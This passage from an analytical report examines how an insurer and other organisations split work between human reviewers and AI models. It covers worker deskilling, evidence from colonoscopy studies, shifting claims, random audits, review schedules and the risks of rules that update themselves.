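| 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 5% | 29% | 12% |
| 1% | 67% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 17% |

If the worker learns only from the machine's failures, a better machine gives her fewer chances to learn, so she must do far more of the work. Most of that increase disappears if she also learns even a little from correct answers. Bauer argues that people learn very little from them, citing research in which wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists. That research shows that bad advice can mislead people, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing from checking good advice. Bauer says the amount workers learn from correct answers is the most valuable number in the model to measure directly.

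The rates of learning and forgetting are also uncertain. With Bauer's rough figures for radiology, people would have to handle 92% of the work at an error rate of 10%, compared with 17% in the table. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) used a different simulation and found that 20% mandatory practice preserved 92% more capability than a baseline in which AI failed 5% of the time. The formula gives 29% practice at that error rate, but that is the amount needed to prevent any loss.

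Giving the clerk practice can be expensive. The model's error rate on the insurer's easy claims is 2%, so under the basic formula she should handle half of them, or 300 of every 1,000 claims overall. Each would cost $10 to review and another $3 because she is less accurate on them than the model. The total of $3,900 is more than the rule saves, so the practice is worth paying for only if the insurer badly needs her to take over when the model breaks down.

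The formula applies only to workers who are less skilled than the machine. Singh and colleagues assume that workers who are better than the machine keep their skill without practice, so their model predicts that the clerk loses no skill on hard claims, where she beats the software. Bainbridge's account of plant operators whose skills faded is a reason to doubt that assumption. The model also assumes that the worker takes over the task when the machine fails. If the insurer's software wrongly pays a claim and nobody notices, the clerk learns nothing from the mistake.

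Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

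The fall was statistically significant, but the study was not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been falling for another reason. Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall, and that a correction to the paper restored a variable omitted from the analysis.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients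 and procedures.

This trial doesn't rule out a loss, because the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%. All the doctors went through the three periods in the same order, and three of the seven less experienced ones did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period.

Neither study tests the formula, because the doctors still performed every colonoscopy. Routing takes cases away from people entirely, which might do more harm and could also stop new employees from learning the skill. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which high school students solved more problems while they had an unrestricted AI tutor. After they lost access, they scored lower than classmates who had never used it.

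Employers can keep people in practice by having them handle a minimum number of cases without AI or commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Shell, for instance, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

### When the cases, the model or the customers change

Even if the clerk's skill stays the same, the claims may change. Suppose vets start offering a new treatment, and 100 of the 600 easy claims now involve it. The model still gives these claims high scores but gets only 70% of them right. Its errors on them rise from two to 30, which costs the insurer $2,800 per 1,000 claims.

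A new version of the model can also make the rule stop working, even if it is more accurate overall, because its scores may be less well calibrated. The insurer should recalculate the threshold on claims with known answers before switching versions.

The clerk may need to adjust too. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, correcting workers' beliefs about a new AI system is particularly valuable when they overrate it. Correcting workers who underrate it doesn't always raise the firm's profit, because their extra effort may have benefited the firm.

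Dishonest customers can learn where the threshold lies by submitting slightly different versions of a claim and seeing which wording gets it paid. Suppose 100 claims score just above the threshold and 91 of them are valid. If 30 false claims join them, only 70% of the claims in that group are valid. Comparing cases on either side of the threshold also stops working, because the two groups are no longer alike. A sudden surplus of claims just above the threshold would be a warning sign.

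### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to find hidden errors is to have people check a random sample of automated cases. Unlike sentinel cases, which test the reviewer, these audits test the model on the cases it receives. They avoid verification bias because the sample includes cases where nobody took action. They also give the clerk some practice on ordinary claims. The insurer can pay each claim first and check it afterwards, so customers don't have to wait.

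If the insurer audits 2% of its automated claims, it pays $180 for 18 audits per 1,000 claims. It needs about 400 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 6.3% to 10%, which would take about 22,000 claims. Auditing 10% would reach 400 audits after about 4,400 claims, but would cost $900 per 1,000 claims, more than half of what the rule saves.

These figures depend on every audit being correct, but the clerk would get 60 of the 900 automated claims wrong, slightly more than the model's 57. If the clerk's and the model's mistakes were unrelated, the two would disagree on about 12% of audited claims, and the clerk would be wrong in roughly half of those disagreements. The insurer would have to settle each disagreement with a more careful check, such as a call to the vet. It would also miss about 9% of the model's errors, because the clerk would make the same mistake.

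A simple random sample can miss problems that affect few people. If cat owners made 2% of automated claims, only about eight of the 400 audits would involve them. The insurer could audit a larger share of their claims and adjust for this when calculating the overall error rate.

Auditing some decisions in this way would do too much harm. A hospital can't do biopsies on a random sample of patients whom nobody suspects of having cancer. The Swedish screening trial relied on later diagnoses instead, which meant waiting two years for the answer.

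An organisation can also assign some cases to the person or the model at random, which gives stronger evidence than comparing cases on either side of a threshold. This is cheapest near the threshold because, if the threshold is roughly right, the clerk and the model cost the insurer about the same there, and splitting those claims randomly between them loses very little money. Further from the threshold, more claims would go to the wrong party and the experiment would cost more.

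### Setting a review date

An organisation can also decide in advance when it will reconsider the rule. Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a week, each review costs $5,000, and one change as harmful as the new treatment happens at an unpredictable time each year. If the next review always catches it, the annual costs are:

| Reviews per year | Cost of reviews | Cost of extra errors before the next review | Total |
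|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $72,800 | $77,800 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $18,200 | $38,200 |
| 12 | $60,000 | $6,067 | $66,067 |

Quarterly reviews are the best of the three, but they need enough data. Auditing 2% of automated claims would give only 234 audits a quarter. The new treatment would raise the error rate on automated claims from 6.3% to 9.4%, and the insurer would need about 540 audits to detect this reliably. That means auditing about 5% of automated claims, at an extra cost of about $23,400 a year. Even then, the insurer might miss a change that happened late in the quarter.

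Some reviews should happen before the next scheduled one. The insurer knows in advance when it will install a new version of the model or change what its policies cover, so it can review the rule before making either change.

### Rules that update themselves

A rule that updates itself could respond to changes sooner, for example by raising the threshold when the model makes more mistakes or sending the clerk fewer claims when her accuracy falls. But it can also respond to bad luck. Suppose the software measures the clerk's accuracy each week on 20 hard claims and stops sending them to her if she gets fewer than 70% right. A clerk whose true accuracy is 85% has about a 2% chance of scoring below 70% in any one week, and about a 68% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

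The software couldn't correct such a mistake without new results from her. Measuring her over 100 claims would almost eliminate these mistakes, but the rule would then take five weeks to react to a real decline. The insurer could also keep sending her a few hard claims at random, at the usual cost per review.

Updating the rule with poor data can make it worse. If the software counts every uncontested decision as correct, it will record about six errors among the 900 automated claims instead of 57. It may then lower the threshold and automate more claims. A dishonest clinic could also exploit the updates by sending hundreds of small, honest claims until the software approves its claims automatically, and then sending false ones.

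Reviewers can also manipulate the rule if they know their measured skill sets their workload. Suppose the clerk earns a fixed salary and wants fewer hard claims. If she gets about 16 more of every 100 hard claims wrong, her measured accuracy falls below 70% and the software stops sending them to her. At ten minutes per claim, she saves nearly 17 hours of work per 1,000 claims. The insurer loses $1,600 on the deliberate mistakes, and then $1,500 per 1,000 claims because the model decides the hard ones. Her mistakes would look much like honest ones, and she could make them by reading less carefully.

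A colleague who stayed accurate might get the extra hard claims for the same salary, so she would be worse off for being good at her job. If the insurer paid clerks per claim instead, they would want to look more accurate than they are.

This argument is based on incentives rather than observations of what reviewers have done. Palomba and colleagues leave both the effect of deferral on people's behaviour and rules that learn while in use to future research.

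A fixed rule weakens these incentives, because a clerk's mistakes this week can't change her workload until the rule is next reviewed. An insurer that wants faster updates could keep each clerk's total hours constant and let the software change only which claims she receives. It could also pay clerks more for difficult claims, though this would make the claim reviews it most needs more expensive. Or it could require a manager to approve the software's proposed changes. This would slow the updates, but the manager could find out why a clerk's accuracy had fallen before taking her claims away.
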